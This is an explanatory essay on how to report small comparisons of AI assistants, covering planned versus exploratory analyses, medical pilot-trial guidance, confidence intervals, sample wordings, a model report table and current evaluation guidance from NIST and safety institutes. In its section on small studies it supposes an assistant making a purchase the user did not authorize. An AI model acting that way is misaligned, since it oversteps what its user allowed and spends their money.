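Many studies contain both exploratory and confirmatory work, so a single label for the whole study is too crude. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* recommends labeling each hypothesis or analysis separately. It also says that pooling several exploratory studies doesn't remove the need for a confirmatory one. If a team runs five small evaluations and chooses each one's threshold late, averaging the results doesn't make them definitive.

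In the invented study, the testers planned to compare A and B on mean final score and on successes at a threshold of 7, while the comparisons at 6, 8 and 9 are exploratory. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* notes that people often treat stating a hypothesis in advance and planning an analysis in advance as the same thing. Here the testers planned the first two comparisons without predicting in the protocol that B would win, so "planned" is a more accurate label for them than "confirmatory."

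### What medical researchers say about pilot trials

Medical researchers often run a small pilot trial before a large one. The main guidance on reporting pilots extends CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting rules for randomized trials. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) defines a definitive trial as one with enough participants to determine whether a treatment works. A pilot's purpose is to find out whether the definitive trial is feasible and how to run it.

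The guidance doesn't recommend testing in a pilot whether the treatment works, because the pilot will usually have too few participants. Researchers would typically report any estimated effects with 95% intervals and without p-values. One of the examples had ten people in each of three groups, about the size of the invented study. Its researchers reported walking speed and distance with intervals, and chose not to test whether the treatment improved them. If researchers do run a test with too few participants, Eldridge and colleagues say they should treat it as secondary and add a caveat.

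If a team will use a pilot to decide whether to run the full study, it also needs to set the rules for that decision beforehand. For a pilot of ten scenarios, the team might write, "We will go ahead if two people agree with the judge on at least 17 of the 20 conversations, and if no more than one conversation breaks." The pilot can also give a rough idea of how often the assistants get different results on the same scenario, which helps in planning the full study.

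The guidance covers randomized trials that lead to a larger one, so it applies to AI evaluations only by analogy. It fits poorly when a company has to choose between A and B and will never run a larger study. Calling ten conversations a pilot would then be misleading, because they are all the evidence there will be. According to *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials*, some medical researchers misuse the word this way, calling a study a pilot because it was small, with no clear intention of running a main study.

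The advice to report intervals without p-values still seems right for most ten-scenario comparisons. The interval of −2 to 69 points shows that zero is barely plausible and that the size of the lead is almost unknown, while p = 0.125 gives less information and can lead readers to conclude that there is "no difference." Testers who named a test in their protocol should report its result anyway, or readers may suspect that they left it out because they didn't like the result.

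### Three ways to write the result

The first version claims too much:

"B is twice as successful as A, completing 80% of user requests compared with 40%."

The percentages are right, but the sentence leaves out the ten scenarios, the threshold and the tied final scores. It also presents "twice" as a fact about user requests in general.

The second hedges too much:

"B may show some tendency toward better outcomes in certain cases, but the sample was small and more research is needed."

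This claim gives readers no number to check, and no result could prove it wrong. It is also less cautious than it looks, because it still suggests that B is better.

A sound version is longer, but every part of it is useful:

"Assistant B reached a score of 7 in eight of ten scenarios and assistant A in four (difference 40 percentage points, 95% interval −2 to 69), but their mean final scores were equal, so the results do not show which assistant is better."

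This hedge gives the specific reason for doubt and lets readers decide how much weight to give it. Words such as "significant," "robust" and "trend" would add little, and "trend" can mislead because it suggests that the difference would keep growing with more data.

### A complete report

A full report of the invented study can be about 150 words long, with a table:

"We compared assistants A and B on ten scenarios we wrote, with one eight-turn conversation each and a simulated user. We registered the protocol first. On our primary measure, the final score, both averaged 6.6 out of 10 (difference 0, 95% interval −0.67 to 0.67). The data do not show that either assistant is better or that the two are equal.

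"On a secondary measure, the results lean toward B. B reached our success threshold of 7 in eight scenarios, and A reached it in four (difference 40 percentage points, 95% interval −2 to 69). B's four extra successes came at turns 5 to 7, and one of those scores had fallen to 5 by the end. A led in unplanned checks of final scores at thresholds of 6, 8 and 9. No person has yet checked the automated judge or the simulated user. We will repeat the comparison on twenty new scenarios, with success as the primary measure."

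| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 10 | same ten scenarios |
| Success threshold | 7 at any turn, set before the first conversation | same | |
| Turn cap | 8 | 8 | |
| Mean final score (primary) | 6.6 (5.2 to 8.0) | 6.6 (5.6 to 7.6) | 0 (−0.67 to 0.67) |
| Successes | 4, or 40% (17% to 69%) | 8, or 80% (49% to 94%) | 40 points (−2 to 69) |
| Successes that ended below 7 | 0 | 1 | |
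| No success by turn 8 | 6 | 2 | |
| Dropouts and reruns | 0 | 0 | |
| Successes by turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 2, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 7, 8 | |
| Restricted mean turns | 5.8 (3.8 to 7.8) | 5.0 (3.3 to 6.7) | −0.8 (−1.61 to 0.01) |
| Method for 95% intervals | Wilson for success, t for scores and turns | same | Bonett-Price for success, paired t for scores and turns |

The row for dropouts matters even when the count is zero, because a blank could mean either that nothing broke or that nobody kept track. Eldridge and colleagues likewise ask researchers to account for every participant who left a trial and say why. A real report would also name the exact versions of the assistants, the judge and the simulated user, and link to the protocol and the scores for each scenario.

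The opening paragraph should make sense to someone who never reads the table. Ten members of an international network of government AI bodies agree on this, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They also want evaluators to do quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.

### What evaluators report now

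Most published benchmarks give less information about uncertainty than that table. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

We can't tell from that figure how many of the 16% used suitable methods, and practice may have improved since 2024. The figure is also approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, averaged over the review's questions). Still, the error would have to be very large for the true share to be more than half.

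The review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their items at random, while 27.0% relied at least partly on convenient existing sets. This matters because an interval describes only the tasks that the test items represent.

Some of evaluators' overconfidence comes from their tools. Arawjo reports that two popular commercial tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, offered no measures of uncertainty when he wrote his 2026 paper. He adds that ChainForge, an earlier tool of his own, encouraged overconfident decisions by drawing bar charts without error bars.

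In January 2026 NIST released draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, which cover setting objectives, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and making qualified claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also warns that automated benchmarks work less well for subjective or changing tasks and for tests that involve people, which describes many conversations.

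Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice on qualified claims. It also asks evaluators to stop presenting a single run as proof that a system is reliable, and to report the worst outcomes alongside the average. Both requests apply to the invented study, which ran each scenario once. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals.

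The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. It also asks evaluators to disclose the judge's model version and instructions, how much of the judge's grading people checked, and any relationship with the company whose system they tested.

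The institute compares that model with one that scores 87, and says that overlapping intervals might mean there's no statistical reason to think the second is better. Overlap is generally a poor test, but the conclusion holds here. If both models answered the same 100 questions, a lead of four is too small to be significant under the exact McNemar test, which requires at least six.

None of this guidance specifies exactly when a small team can write "B is better." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, because that definition limits what they can claim later, and to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. But interpreting results is outside its scope. Arawjo similarly complains that official calls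 for intervals don't specify which methods to use on small samples.

### When a small study is enough

A small study can meet these requirements if the difference is large enough, because they concern the interval. If B had succeeded in all ten scenarios and A in none, the exact test would give p = 0.002, and the Bonett-Price interval for B's lead would run from 52 points to the maximum of 100. Ten scenarios would be enough to show that B has a large lead on similar tasks, as scored by the judge.

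The other requirements become more important when a difference is that large. A score of zero out of ten may mean that the assistant can't do the tasks, but it may also mean that the judge can't read its output format or that a login expired. The CORE-Bench result that rose from 42% to 95% shows how much grading faults and a restrictive setup can lower a score. Faults like these can affect every conversation, producing a large, consistent gap that looks convincing. Reading a few failed transcripts is a quick way to find them.

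A single conversation can also prove that something is possible. If an assistant makes one purchase the user didn't authorize, and a person confirms it from the transcript and order log, the claim that it can do this is definitive and needs no interval. In the invented study, scenario 8 could prove that B can reach a good answer and then lose it, once someone confirms that the drop from 7 to 5 wasn't a scoring error.

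One unauthorized purchase in ten conversations is enough to show that the assistant can make one, but not to estimate the rate precisely, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2% to 40%. Finding none in ten conversations would not prove that it never happens. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about 30%.

A decision may not require a definitive claim. *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation* argues that laboratory evidence has to be strong enough to justify the expense and moral burden of testing a treatment on patients. By the same reasoning, if A and B cost the same and a team can switch back within an hour, B's lead in successes is a good reason to try B first. Signing a three-year contract for B would require stronger evidence, because the team could not easily reverse that decision.

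### When "directional" becomes a cover

A more worrying objection is that readers will ignore the label. A team can write in the title that results "lean toward B," let everyone conclude that B won, and answer any challenge by saying the claim was only directional. The team is then using "directional" to excuse weak evidence, much as others call a small trial a "pilot" when no further trial follows.

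The objection is largely right, and a definition can't fix the problem, but testers can make the label harder to abuse. They can put the counts and the interval in the same sentence as the directional claim, so that anyone who quotes the sentence has to include the uncertainty or visibly cut it. They can keep directional claims out of titles and summary charts, where qualifications tend to disappear. If the main measure shows no direction, they should say so before mentioning a secondary measure that does.

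It also helps to swap the assistants' names and ask whether the team would still have written the sentence. A leads at final-score thresholds of 8 and 9. If the team wouldn't say the results lean toward A because of those leads, it should be equally careful about B's lead at 7. B's case is somewhat stronger, since the protocol named 7 in advance and B's lead there is larger. But a team that had hoped A would win might well have described the same ten scenarios as a tie.
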